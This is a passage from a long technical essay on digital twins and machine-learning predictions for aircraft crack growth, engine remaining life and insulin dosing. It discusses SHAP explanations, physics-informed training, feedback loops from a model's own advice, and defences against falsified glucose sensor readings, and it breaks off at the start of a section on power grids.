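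A crack-growth model uses the loads on an individual aircraft to calculate how fast a crack should be growing. For engines, researchers often train a neural network on sensor records from engines that wore out, then use it to predict how many flights another engine has left. Both models help engineers decide when to inspect a part, but the reasons behind their predictions are very different.

### From a fleet-wide rule to one airframe

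*Digital Engineering for Improved Aircraft Structural Integrity Program Execution* (Babish, 2023) traces the US Air Force's inspection rule to a series of accidents. In 1958, structural failures in flight destroyed five B-47 bombers within a month. The Air Force began testing full-scale airframes in the laboratory and calculated their safe lives by dividing the flight hours they survived by a safety factor. It then lost an F-111 in 1969 and an F-5 in 1970, both far short of their safe lives, because the method did not account for defects from manufacture or service. Since 1975, engineers have assumed that each critical part already contains a crack. They calculate how long the crack would take to reach a critical size and schedule an inspection at half that time.

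Engineers commonly calculate crack growth from a relation called the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

Here, a is the crack length, N is the number of load cycles, Δσ is the change in stress during each cycle, and Y corrects for the shape of the part. ΔK is the range of the stress intensity factor, which measures how strongly the load pulls the crack open. Engineers measure the constants C and m on samples of the metal. A longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster.

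Suppose m is 3, C is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ (with lengths in metres and stresses in megapascals) and Y is 1. The part goes through 50 equal load cycles per flight hour and breaks when the crack reaches 20 mm.

| Starting crack | Stress range | Hours until the part breaks | Inspection due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 mm | 100 MPa | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1.27 mm | 110 MPa | 2,300 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 mm | 100 MPa | 13,400 | 6,700 |

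Raising the stress by 10% shortens the part's life by a quarter, so how each aircraft is flown matters. The size of the starting crack matters even more. *Development and Demonstration of Damage Tolerance Airframe Digital Twin Methods and Tools* (Bombardier, Renaud and Liao, 2023) gives 1.27 mm as the size of corner crack that the rule assumes an inspector could miss in a bolt hole. Flaws in newly machined aluminium are typically much smaller, so the rule leads to many inspections that find nothing. The rule also has a good safety record. According to Babish, the Air Force loses about three aircraft per ten million flight hours to structural failure, roughly a tenth of its non-combat losses.

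The Air Force already adjusts inspection intervals to each aircraft's recorded use. Its airframe digital twin programme aims to go further by replacing fleet-wide safety factors with a probabilistic analysis of each aircraft (Kobryn, 2020, *The Digital Twin Concept*). A structures engineer decides when to require an inspection and has to justify the decision to the operator, who wants few inspections and plenty of notice. Fixed safety factors can also be hard to justify. The Royal Canadian Air Force does not track the loads on certain flap attachments of its CF-188 fighters, and instead scales their certified life by a factor of 1.5. Bombardier and colleagues know of no strong scientific basis for that figure.

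### What a clean inspection changes

Bombardier and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada built a twin of those flap attachments. The size of an undetected crack is unknown, so the twin uses a distribution of possible sizes. It simulates the growth of millions of cracks over the aircraft's recorded flights, corrects the distribution after each inspection, and forecasts growth under expected future flying.

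The correction uses Bayes' theorem. If the inspector finds nothing, the rule is:

new probability of a size ∝ old probability × (1 − chance of detecting a crack of that size)

The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Crack size | Probability before | Chance of detection | Probability if the inspector finds nothing | Probability if the inspector finds a crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 90% | 5% | 96.3% | 40% |
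| 1.5 mm | 8% | 60% | 3.6% | 43% |
| 3 mm | 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 17% |

A clean inspection cuts the chance of a 3 mm crack from 2% to about 0.1%. This result depends heavily on the 95% chance of detection, so an engineer who doubts the result knows to question that number. *Airframe Digital Twin Spiral 1* (Wang, Asher and colleagues, 2017) describes trials of ultrasonic probes on sample panels. The probes easily detected cracks of 2.5 mm or more, but gave weak signals or none for cracks of 0.6 mm. One type of fastener, the Jo-Bolt, also seemed to make nearby cracks harder to detect, possibly by squeezing them shut. If the real chance of detecting a 3 mm crack beside a Jo-Bolt were 50%, the chance that one remained after a clean inspection would be 1.1%, ten times the figure in the table.

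The starting distribution of crack sizes is another weak point. Bombardier and colleagues found that it strongly affects the calculated risk of failure over time, and data are scarcest for the rare large flaws that may dominate that risk. One of their simpler approaches, widening the distribution until one in 100,000 parts started with a crack longer than 3.18 mm, is easy to explain but is still an assumption.

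### The full-scale wing test

Wang and colleagues planned a laboratory test of an airframe twin for the Air Force, using two wings from fighter aircraft. Thirteen actuators would bend and twist the outer wing to imitate up to 16,000 hours of flying, while the twin tracked ten places where cracks might start. Inspectors would check those places at regular intervals and feed the results into the twin. The Air Force would also withhold some of the flight-recorder data to test how well the twin works with gaps. The planners later dropped one of the ten places from the inspection list because inspectors could not reach it with the rig in place.

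This twin is a hybrid of physics and machine learning. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, converts flight-recorder data into bending and twisting loads. The developers trained it on output from a flight simulator. For cracks at the corners of bolt holes, a neural network supplies the function G in this equation for the stress intensity factor:

K = ∬ σ(x, y) G(x, y) dx dy

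The integral covers the face of the crack. σ is the stress pulling the crack open at each point, and G gives the effect of that stress at the crack's edge. The developers trained the network on detailed structural simulations by Lockheed Martin. With m = 3, a 10% overestimate of K makes the predicted growth rate 33% too high. An error in the learned part can therefore make the prediction wrong even when the physics is correct and the explanation is plausible.

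The physics helped the engineers catch one mistake before the test began. An early structural model treated the bolts as if they were welded to the wing. At one bolt hole, it predicted a stress of about 660 MPa that fell to about 170 MPa within 1.3 mm, and a crack that ran along the edge of the hole instead of outward. The engineers recognised that cracks in bolted wing joints don't normally form in that direction, and they traced the problem to the bolts. When they changed the model to let the bolts move against the sides of their holes, the predicted crack pointed outward. A network trained to go straight from flight data to a risk score would not have predicted a crack direction for them to question.

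Wang and colleagues also published forecasts of the chance that each place would fail on any one flight. The twin calls for an inspection if this chance is above 1 in 10 million, but it checks only every 200 flight hours. At one place on the lower wing skin, the forecast passed the threshold within a few hours and stayed above it until the first inspection, so the threshold does not cap the risk between inspections.

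These forecasts used only 1,000 simulated cracks at each place. That is far too few to measure a chance of 1 in 10 million, so the software spreads each failure over the hours before it. The result therefore depends on how far ahead the engineers forecast. At another place, the forecast chance of failure stayed at or below about 10⁻¹⁹ for 2,000 hours. When Wang and colleagues extended the forecast to 10,000 hours, a simulated crack failed soon after 2,000 hours, which raised the estimates for the hours before it. They recommend forecasting at least as far as the next inspection. A figure such as 10⁻¹⁹ seems to mean little more than that none of the 1,000 cracks failed within the forecast.

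Kobryn reported in 2020 that the experiment was running at 200 simulated flights per working week. Each flight lasts about an hour, so 16,000 hours would take about 80 weeks. Neither Kobryn nor Wang and colleagues give results, so their accounts show how the twin works but not whether it predicted the cracks correctly. *A Digital Twin Feasibility Study (Part II)* (Leser, Warner and colleagues, 2019) describes a related approach at NASA, which used damage measurements on a test specimen to reduce the uncertainty in its predicted fatigue life.

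### Predicting engine life from sensors

An engine's many parts wear in different ways, and no single equation like the Paris law covers them all, so learning the pattern of wear from data is attractive. Researchers usually test neural networks that do this on records from C-MAPSS, NASA's simulator of a large turbofan engine. NASA researchers released the records in 2008 for a competition and as a public benchmark.

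The simplest of the benchmark's four sets has 100 engines for training and 100 for testing, all with wear in the high-pressure compressor. Each flight adds one row of data, with three operating settings and 21 sensor readings, including temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds. The training records continue until the engine fails, while the test records stop earlier and the network has to predict how many flights remain before failure.

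Researchers often report the average size of the error, but the competition's score penalised late predictions more than early ones. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, the penalty for one engine is:

e^(d/10) − 1 if the prediction is too long

e^(−d/13) − 1 if it is too short

Overestimating an engine's remaining life by 30 flights adds a penalty of about 19 points, while underestimating it by 30 adds about 9. The larger penalty for overestimates fits the intended use, because an engine failing before its inspection is worse than an unnecessary inspection.

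A network that scores well on simulated data has learned how wear develops in the simulator. Real engines differ because crews wash compressors, mechanics replace sensors, and airlines fly through dust that the simulation may not represent. The network also models engines in general rather than one particular engine, so it is not a digital twin on its own.

### How SHAP scores two sensors

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a widely used feature attribution method. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. The analyst adds the inputs to the model one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

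A hypothetical network uses two inputs, exhaust temperature and compressor pressure, to predict how many flights an engine has left. For an average engine, it predicts 100. The engine under study has a high exhaust temperature and low compressor pressure.

| Readings from this engine | Predicted flights left |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Temperature only | 80 |
| Pressure only | 90 |
| Both | 50 |

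If the analyst adds temperature first, the prediction falls by 20. If pressure comes first, adding temperature lowers it by a further 40. The scores are:

Temperature: (−20 − 40) / 2 = −30 flights

Pressure: (−10 − 30) / 2 = −20 flights

The scores add up to −50, the whole difference between the prediction for this engine and the average prediction. SHAP scores always add up to this difference, so an engineer can see how much each input contributed to the network's prediction, but not why the engine is hot.

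### Two thermometers and one worn compressor

Now suppose the network's inputs are T₁ and T₂, the readings of two exhaust thermometers in degrees above normal. The two readings always agreed in the training data, and both are currently 8. Three networks could have learned the following rules.

| Network | Rule for flights left | Prediction | SHAP score of T₁ | SHAP score of T₂ | Prediction if T₁ drifts to 12 |
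|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 − 5T₁ | 60 | −40 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 100 − 5T₂ | 60 | 0 | −40 | 60 |
| C | 100 − 2.5T₁ − 2.5T₂ | 60 | −20 | −20 | 50 |

No accuracy test on the past data could distinguish these networks, because they give the same prediction whenever the thermometers agree. Each network has different SHAP scores, which correctly describe that network. If a worn compressor is heating the exhaust, none of the scores identifies the wear as the cause, because compressor wear is not an input.

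The scores are still useful for checking the network's robustness, because they show that network A depends entirely on the first thermometer. A fault in that thermometer would directly affect the prediction. In the last column, a sensor error alone lowers the prediction by 20 flights.

The scores also depend on how the analyst fills in a missing reading. The table uses the normal value, so the network is run on an engine whose thermometers differ by 8 degrees, and the data contain no such engine. The analyst could instead infer the missing reading from the other thermometer. Either reading alone would then be enough to predict 60 flights, and both thermometers would score −20 in all three networks, even though Network A does not use the second one.

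*Uncertainty-aware explainable AI as a foundational paradigm for digital twins* (2024) cautions that Shapley-based methods differ in how they estimate scores and in what the scores mean. It also cautions that LIME, which explains an individual prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs for similar inputs, can give unstable and inconsistent explanations. D'Elia, Termine and Flammini (2025), in *Towards explainable decision support using hybrid neural models for logistic terminal automation*, add that both approaches may mislead when inputs are correlated and that neither is guaranteed to identify a true causal path.

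A maintenance engineer may want to know whether washing the compressor would extend the engine's life more than repairing the turbine. The engineer can't tell from either set of SHAP scores, because they don't estimate the effects of an intervention.

### What physics and causal graphs add

A physics-informed network tries to make predictions agree with a known law by penalising violations during training:

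training loss = error against the data + λ × violation of the law

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the law counts. For a crack, the violation could be the difference between the growth rate the network predicts and the rate from the Paris law. But the violation is only one term in a sum, so the network can break the law to fit the data better. Suppose measurement error makes a crack seem to shrink between two inspections, and λ is 0.1.

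| Predicted crack | Error against the data | Violation of the law | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as the law requires | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shrinks between inspections | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Training favours the prediction that the crack shrinks, which is physically wrong. Setting λ to 1 would reverse the choice, with a loss of 4 for the other prediction and 11 for the shrinking crack, but it would not guarantee that the network obeys the physical law. Developers calculate the violation only at selected points, and the network may violate the law between them or in conditions that training never covered. The approach also assumes that the law is right for the part. If corrosion is speeding up the crack, a strong penalty pulls the prediction towards a growth rate that is too low.

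Developers can guarantee some properties by building them into the network. For instance, if the network outputs the logarithm of the growth rate, the rate is always positive and the predicted crack can never shrink, though the rate could still be ten times too high or too low.

A hybrid model, such as the Air Force's wing twin with its learned G or the airspace twin with its learned drag, satisfies its physical equation in every prediction. Its developers assume that the equation has the right form and that the learned quantities remain accurate in the conditions of use. They can check these assumptions more easily than a whole network, by comparing each learned quantity with a detailed simulation or a measurement.

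A causal graph represents causes and effects as arrows between variables. For the engine with two thermometers, arrows would run from compressor wear to each thermometer and to remaining life. No arrow would run from a thermometer to remaining life, so the graph would correctly imply that replacing a thermometer cannot extend the engine's life. D'Elia and colleagues propose a three-stage method that converts raw data into variables people understand, learns a causal graph of those variables, and then learns equations that follow the graph. Their example is a freight terminal where train delays rise with truck traffic, and the graph is meant to help planners find out whether the trucks cause the delays.

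The proposal concerns logistics, so its use for engines is speculative. Learning a causal graph from records also usually requires assuming no unmeasured confounding. For example, hot weather could both raise exhaust temperatures and speed up wear, and a method with no weather data might draw a causal arrow between exhaust temperature and wear. Researchers could test a graph of a simulated engine more directly by changing the compressor's wear in C-MAPSS and recording which sensor readings change, but the result would hold only for the simulator.

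### Whether explanations help anyone decide

Researchers can check whether an explanation is stable by retraining the same network from a different random starting point. If two thermometers give matching readings, the explanation might assign all of the credit to one after the first training run and to the other after the second. An engineer who acted on the explanation would then inspect a different thermometer each time the developers retrained the network.

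Engineers can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model by resetting the highest-scoring input to its normal value and seeing whether the prediction changes as the score implies. Network A's explanation would pass because resetting T₁ raises the network's prediction from 60 flights to 100. Network B's would pass in the same way with T₂. An explanation can therefore pass this test perfectly and still omit the worn compressor.

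Neither check shows whether an explanation improves maintenance. To test that, researchers could randomly assign engineers to receive predictions with explanations or predictions alone. Some cases should contain a faulty sensor or a wrong prediction. They could then count how often each group missed a worn part, ordered an unnecessary inspection or accepted bad advice.

*Explainability in Digital Twins* (Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar, 2025) reviews work on explaining simulation-based twins, drawing on five literature databases and search engines. The search found so little that it was widened to simulations in general. The paper's table lists eight approaches, none for aircraft maintenance. The only one from aviation, on air traffic management, trains a surrogate for a simulator and applies SHAP to the surrogate, so the scores explain the simulator only as well as the surrogate approximates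 it. Because the review concentrates on simulation models, it does not measure how much research exists on neural networks that predict engine wear, such as those tested on C-MAPSS.

Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar also distinguish explanations by audience. Developers want technical detail, people who assure a system want evidence that it meets its requirements, and users want clear reasons as they work. SHAP scores seem best suited to developers, who can use them to find a network that relies too heavily on one sensor. A maintenance engineer might learn more from a predicted crack size and the loads behind it than from these scores.

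Some evidence about decisions comes from other kinds of work. The 2024 article on uncertainty-aware explanation cites an experiment in which people relied less blindly on a decision aid when it displayed its uncertainty. It also cites a study in which exaggerated claims about an untrustworthy AI system made users worse at judging its reliability. The article is a perspective, D'Elia and colleagues' paper is a proposal, and Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar's is a review. None of them tested explanations on engineers making maintenance decisions, so none supports a claim that SHAP scores make maintenance safer.

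### When tested accuracy is enough

An engineer could reasonably prefer an unexplained prediction that is usually right to a well-explained one that is often wrong. This preference makes sense when the outcome is soon known, conditions stay similar and a mistake does little harm. Suppose a network chooses which engines a workshop examines first, but mechanics still examine every engine within fixed limits. The workshop would soon learn whether the network was choosing well, and a bad choice would mostly waste time. SHAP scores might help developers improve the network, but the workshop could rely on the network's record.

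The argument is much weaker for rare and catastrophic failures, because nobody can collect enough of them to measure accuracy directly. If n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a part fails on fewer than 1 in 10 million flights would take about 30 million flights without a failure. Two wings that each survived 16,000 flights would show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 10,000. If a network made no dangerously late prediction for 100 test engines, it could still make one for up to 3% of similar engines.

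Nobody can test the prediction directly, so engineers test its parts separately. They can measure crack growth in metal samples, strain in a wing under a known load, and the share of known cracks that inspectors find. A physically grounded explanation is valuable because it divides the prediction into parts that can be tested. Engineers still have to assume that the parts fit together as the model requires, which is one reason to test whole structures as well. Babish concludes from five decades of results that analysis cannot replace most full-scale ground and flight testing in the medium term.

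Structural models and full-scale fatigue tests can both miss a place where a crack will start. In 2017, a crew chief found a large crack in a T-38 training jet's longeron, a structural member that runs along the fuselage. Aerospace Testing International reported that neither the tests nor the models had predicted a crack there. The Air Force grounded every T-38, and crews inspected the whole fleet by eye within four days.

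## Insulin dosing when a twin's advice changes its own data

A person with type 1 diabetes can get a new glucose reading every five minutes, so errors in a glucose forecast show up much sooner than errors in a forecast about a crack in an aircraft. But each reading depends partly on the insulin the software recommended, so developers who use the readings to update a twin are observing the effects of its advice as well as the patient's body.

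People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can end in a seizure or loss of consciousness. Doctors usually aim for a glucose level of 70 to 180 mg/dL and judge treatment by time in range, the share of the day a patient's glucose is between those limits.

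Automated insulin delivery works as a loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. A model of the patient predicts where glucose is heading, a dosing algorithm chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. The body responds over several hours, and the sensor measures the result. Most users still have to tell the system about meals. A common mealtime rule is:

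dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / insulin sensitivity

Suppose a person eats 60 g of carbohydrate, needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g, and has a glucose level of 200 mg/dL against a target of 140. If one unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, the dose is 8 units, with 6 for the meal and 2 to correct the high glucose. If one unit actually lowers it by 60, the correction should have been one unit, and the extra unit takes the person down to about 80, close to the lower limit. A twin that estimates these settings therefore directly affects safety.

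### How a simulator took the place of animal trials

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator to test dosing algorithms before patients used them. It is mechanistic and contains no machine learning. Its equations describe how carbohydrate passes from the stomach into the blood, how the liver releases glucose, and how tissues take it up. The model has 26 free parameters, and each set of values defines one virtual patient. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a population of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, and models of the errors in three commercial sensors and of insulin delivery by two pumps.

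The FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of dosing algorithms. In April, it allowed a clinical trial to begin based on simulation alone. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large virtual population represents the differences between people better than a small group of animals, and that developers can test extreme situations on it in a fraction of the time.

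Researchers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", which overstates what the agency accepted. In guidance from November 2012, the FDA describes simulation as a reasonable nonclinical tool that can support starting and expanding human trials. Developers still had to run clinical studies before they could sell a system, and the agency expected most systems to need another study after approval. The acceptance also did not establish that the simulator could predict a particular person's response. Kovatchev and colleagues caution that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. As with the tests of Pulse, simulation provides stronger grounds for rejecting an algorithm than for certifying it.

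*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the accepted version underestimated hypoglycaemia, the harm that an overdosing algorithm would cause. In 2013, the simulator's developers changed how insulin acts at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The 2008 version also held each patient's insulin sensitivity constant through the day, because there was too little data on how it varied. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) reports that a later version extended the simulator's valid use from single meals to single days. The simulator still left out physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, so an algorithm could pass every simulated test and yet give too much insulin to someone who goes for a run.

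These gaps matter more when people use the system alone at home than at the start of a trial, when doctors watch each participant closely.

### A trial of personal twins

Boris Kovatchev's team at Virginia later fitted the simulator's model to individuals. In a trial published in May 2025, 72 adults with type 1 diabetes who already used automated insulin delivery each received a personal twin. Software used their data to suggest new pump settings every two weeks. Participants could also replay past days with different settings, such as a lower overnight insulin rate, and see how their glucose might have changed.

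According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, every participant spent two weeks on their usual system, four weeks with added graphs and risk information, and 16 weeks with the information, the suggested settings and the simulation tool. They were randomly assigned to go through these stages in that order or in reverse. Participants and staff knew which stage each participant was in.

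Time in range rose from 72% to 77%, or about 70 more minutes a day, according to the University of Virginia's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* (2025). HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Myshko's *Digital Twin Technology Enhances Blood Sugar Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) reports no adverse events, no increase in the risk of hypoglycaemia and one dropout, for unrelated reasons. Information alone brought no additional benefit.

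The gain in time in range is useful, but the trial cannot show whether participants learned from experimenting or simply got better settings, because the stage with the twin combined automatic suggestions with the simulation tool. Myshko also reports that improvements lasted up to six weeks after the twin was switched off. For participants who had the twin first, those six weeks were their entire comparison period, so the benefit probably carried over into it and made the twin look less effective. The stages being compared were also too short for HbA1c to reflect each one separately, so its fall is closer to a before-and-after result.

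A later announcement from the University of Virginia, *Center for Diabetes Technology Researchers Highlight Human-Machine Collaboration for Diabetes Management* (2026), reports that HbA1c fell by "up to 1.2%" among participants who started with higher levels. This is the best result, not the typical one, and people with unusually high readings tend to have lower ones later even without treatment.

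There is less evidence on harm. If none of 72 people had a severe event, the true rate over a similar period could still be about 4%. The trial also excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis, or a seizure or loss of consciousness from hypoglycaemia, in the previous year, and a wrong setting would put these people at greatest risk.

### When the twin learns from its own advice

Suppose a twin's settings deliver 10% too much insulin. The user feels their glucose falling and eats a biscuit without recording it. The data now show extra insulin and only a small fall in glucose, as they would for someone whose body responds weakly to insulin. An automatic update could raise the dose further. If the user had recorded the biscuit, the same update could have recognised the excess and lowered the dose.

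In the simplest version of this loop, each update multiplies the error by a fixed factor:

error after n updates = starting error × factorⁿ

In the last column of the table, each update adds a new error of 2 percentage points, the kind of error a sensor might cause if it always reads slightly high.

| Updates | Factor 1.2 | Factor 0.8 | Factor 0.8, plus 2 points each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
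| 1 | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| 8 | 43% | 2% | 10% |

The twin gets worse as it collects more data if the factor is above 1 and corrects itself if the factor is below 1, although a small, persistent fault can still keep the error at its original size. Eight updates would take 16 weeks at the pace of the Virginia trial. The rise in average time in range is evidence against widespread runaway errors over that period, but an average could hide a few participants whose settings drifted.

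Developers can estimate the factor before using a twin on patients. They can put a known error into the settings of a virtual patient, let the twin advise and update several times, and measure whether the error grows. The virtual patient would need to eat unrecorded snacks and ignore some advice, because real people's reactions are part of the feedback loop.

*Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* describes a type 2 diabetes trial with such a loop, although the twin did not dose insulin. A neural network advised ten people on diet and activity through daily text messages. Its developers retrained it every week on newly collected data, which the previous week's messages may have influenced. The network reached at least 80% prediction accuracy, but prediction accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether its advice was good.

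### Why a more accurate forecast can give worse doses

The personal twins in the Virginia trial used a mechanistic model whose equations require insulin to lower glucose. Kovatchev now wants the field to move to AI that learns continuously from data, according to the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026). A learned model does not guarantee that insulin lowers glucose, because it estimates insulin's effect from records of how people dosed themselves.

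Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, tested the consequences on ten virtual adults in an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator. They trained a neural network for each adult on simulated days in which insulin doses followed the usual mealtime rule. They compared these networks with the forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin delivery system, which represents the effects of carbohydrate and insulin separately. To choose each mealtime dose, they used the forecaster being tested to predict glucose over the next four hours for 50 randomly drawn doses, then picked the dose with the lowest predicted risk.

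| Measure | Neural network | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error at 30 minutes, under usual dosing | 11.6 mg/dL | 18.5 mg/dL |
| Error at four hours, for doses that suit the meal as in training | 22.7 mg/dL | 48.7 mg/dL |
| Error at four hours, for other doses | 62.8 mg/dL | 50.4 mg/dL |
| Median time in range when choosing doses | 77% | 86% |

The network did better on the usual accuracy test but led to worse treatment, including more hypoglycaemia. In its training data, large doses nearly always came with large meals, so it could not separate their effects. When Lee and colleagues gave it a dose without a meal, it tended to underestimate the fall in glucose or even predict a rise. They found the same close link between meals and insulin in a widely used set of real patient records. However, they do not conclude that rules outperform machine learning in general, and a test on ten virtual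 adults would be too small to support that.

In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in neural twins of real patients, 13 from Manchester and 12 from an American dataset. People often take insulin when their glucose is already rising, so a network can learn to associate insulin with high glucose, just as hospital records can make a treatment given to the sickest patients look harmful. When the twins forecast one or two hours ahead using their own predictions as inputs, all of them were less accurate than simply assuming that glucose would stay at its last value. A developer who ranked models by accuracy would therefore choose that assumption, even though it cannot represent any effect of treatment.

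Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose a dose-response audit. The developer raises the insulin input in steps, holds everything else fixed, and checks that predicted glucose falls. Twins trained with a penalty for responses in the wrong direction predicted a steeper fall than unconstrained ones in both groups. The audit checks only the direction of the response, so a twin could pass and still predict half the real fall. A dosing algorithm that used this twin to aim for a particular glucose level would then give too much insulin.

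### A harmful model that still looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients without its predictions starting to fail, so developers can't rely on failing predictions to reveal the harm. In the paper's main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with an end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

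The numbers below are invented, and each group has the same number of patients. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Treat only those with good forecasts | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

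The policy halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, and the model's score improves. Conversely, if doctors give extra treatment to patients with poor forecasts and it works, those patients do better than predicted, and the hospital might withdraw a useful model because its accuracy has dropped. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with rising scores across ordinary treatment effects as well as extreme ones.

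Checking calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, would reveal a discrepancy here, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after its introduction only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it where treatment makes no difference. A loss of calibration therefore shows that the model has affected outcomes, but not whether it has helped. Retraining the model on the new records would remove the discrepancy, because it would then predict 20% survival, but it would still recommend no treatment.

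The proof does not carry over directly to insulin. It covers a single yes-or-no treatment, patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature, and a model that the hospital introduces once and never updates. Insulin doses vary continuously, and users take them many times a day. Dosing has two advantages over that case. Glucose responds within hours, so developers can monitor time in range and hypoglycaemia instead of relying on forecast accuracy. A dosing model predicts glucose separately for each possible dose. If the model has learned the effect of insulin correctly, this is close to what van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

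The warning about monitoring does apply to insulin dosing. If a twin forecasts high glucose and the pump prevents it, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. If a twin forecasts that someone's glucose will be high after dinner whatever they do, and they stop trying to correct it, the forecast comes true.

### What happens when readings are false

Someone who can alter the sensor's readings can affect the dose without touching the pump. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) studies manipulated readings that make a neural network forecast high glucose for a person whose glucose is normal or low. An app that trusted the forecast would recommend insulin the person did not need. The paper's proposed defence includes an anomaly detector to screen out manipulated readings, and the patient has to approve each dose. Approval may add little protection if the patient sees only the false reading.

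The researchers used recorded patient data and a published forecasting model, because manufacturers often keep their models confidential. Their experiments can therefore reveal a weakness in this kind of network, but they do not measure the risk to users of any particular product.

*GlucOS* (2024) describes defences later in the loop. Its developers gave virtual patients a dosing algorithm that tried to deliver ten times the insulin required. A separate limiter restrained the algorithm, and glucose still stayed in range more than 70% of the time on average. The developers also attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the pump's control software to add, drop and change commands. The system detected every manipulation.

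Neither of these tests involved false glucose readings. A limiter that calculates a safe dose from the same sensor could approve an overdose if the sensor data were wrong. An anomaly detector may also miss false readings that are consistent with one another, a problem that engineers have studied closely in power grids. False readings could do harm even after they stop if the twin updates itself, because it would keep the settings it learned from them.

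### What the safeguards cost

A fixed maximum dose works even when the sensor, the twin and the algorithm are all wrong. The FDA asks developers to identify any such limits in their software. However, a limit low enough to prevent every overdose would also leave some large meals undertreated. In the *GlucOS* simulations, a learned model with the limiter kept patients in range 87% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple, safe model alone. That is a good reason to keep the learned model, but measuring how much the limiter reduces time in range would require a comparison with the same model without the limiter. Dose limits are also poor at stopping slow drift. In the loop with a factor of 1.2, a limit that took effect at 30% too much insulin would not act until the seventh update.

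An alarm can catch errors that a dose limit allows, but only if it has its own source of information. A finger-prick blood test is independent of the sensor, but it takes effort and gives one reading at a time. A second sensor costs money and may share the first one's faults if it is the same model. False alarms are another problem. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so an alarm that wrongly went off for 1% of them would sound about three times a day, and many users would start to ignore it.

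Occasional randomisation addresses the feedback problem directly. If software sometimes raises or lowers a dose slightly at random, the change does not depend on the meal, the user's habits or the twin's earlier advice, so its effect on glucose shows what insulin does. The drawback is that some doses differ from the one the system considers best, and the effects of small changes take many meals to detect. Suppose a typical mealtime dose is 6 units, one unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, and glucose after meals varies with a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL. With random changes of 5% up or down, an 80% chance of detecting any effect would require about 240 meals, or 80 days. Changes of 10% would require about 60 meals, but each would carry more risk.

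Randomisation can also test the whole system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomise which doctors or clinics have access to a model. For insulin, researchers could randomly assign clinics to a twin that keeps updating or to a fixed version, then compare time in range and severe hypoglycaemia. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, especially if severe events are rare, and developers might replace the twin before the trial ended.

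Freezing the model breaks the loop completely, because new data no longer change the advice. It also gives developers one version to test and a fixed baseline for comparing later versions. But people gain weight, fall ill and change their routines, and a frozen twin would gradually stop matching them. The Virginia team adjusted settings every two weeks for this reason.

Developers can compromise by freezing the equations and letting only a few settings change within fixed ranges. The FDA's guidance for trials takes this approach. Developers list the lowest and highest value of each adjustable setting and check combinations of these values for unsafe doses. They can then change the settings within those ranges without notifying the agency. The ranges have to be wide enough to follow a patient whose needs change, but wider ranges leave more room for a self-reinforcing error to grow.

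## False measurements and cascading failure in power grids

Grid operators can't inspect every line and substation themselves, so they judge whether the network is safe from a live model that software fits to meter readings. If the model is wrong, they may believe the grid can survive the next fault when it can't.

### The model behind the control room

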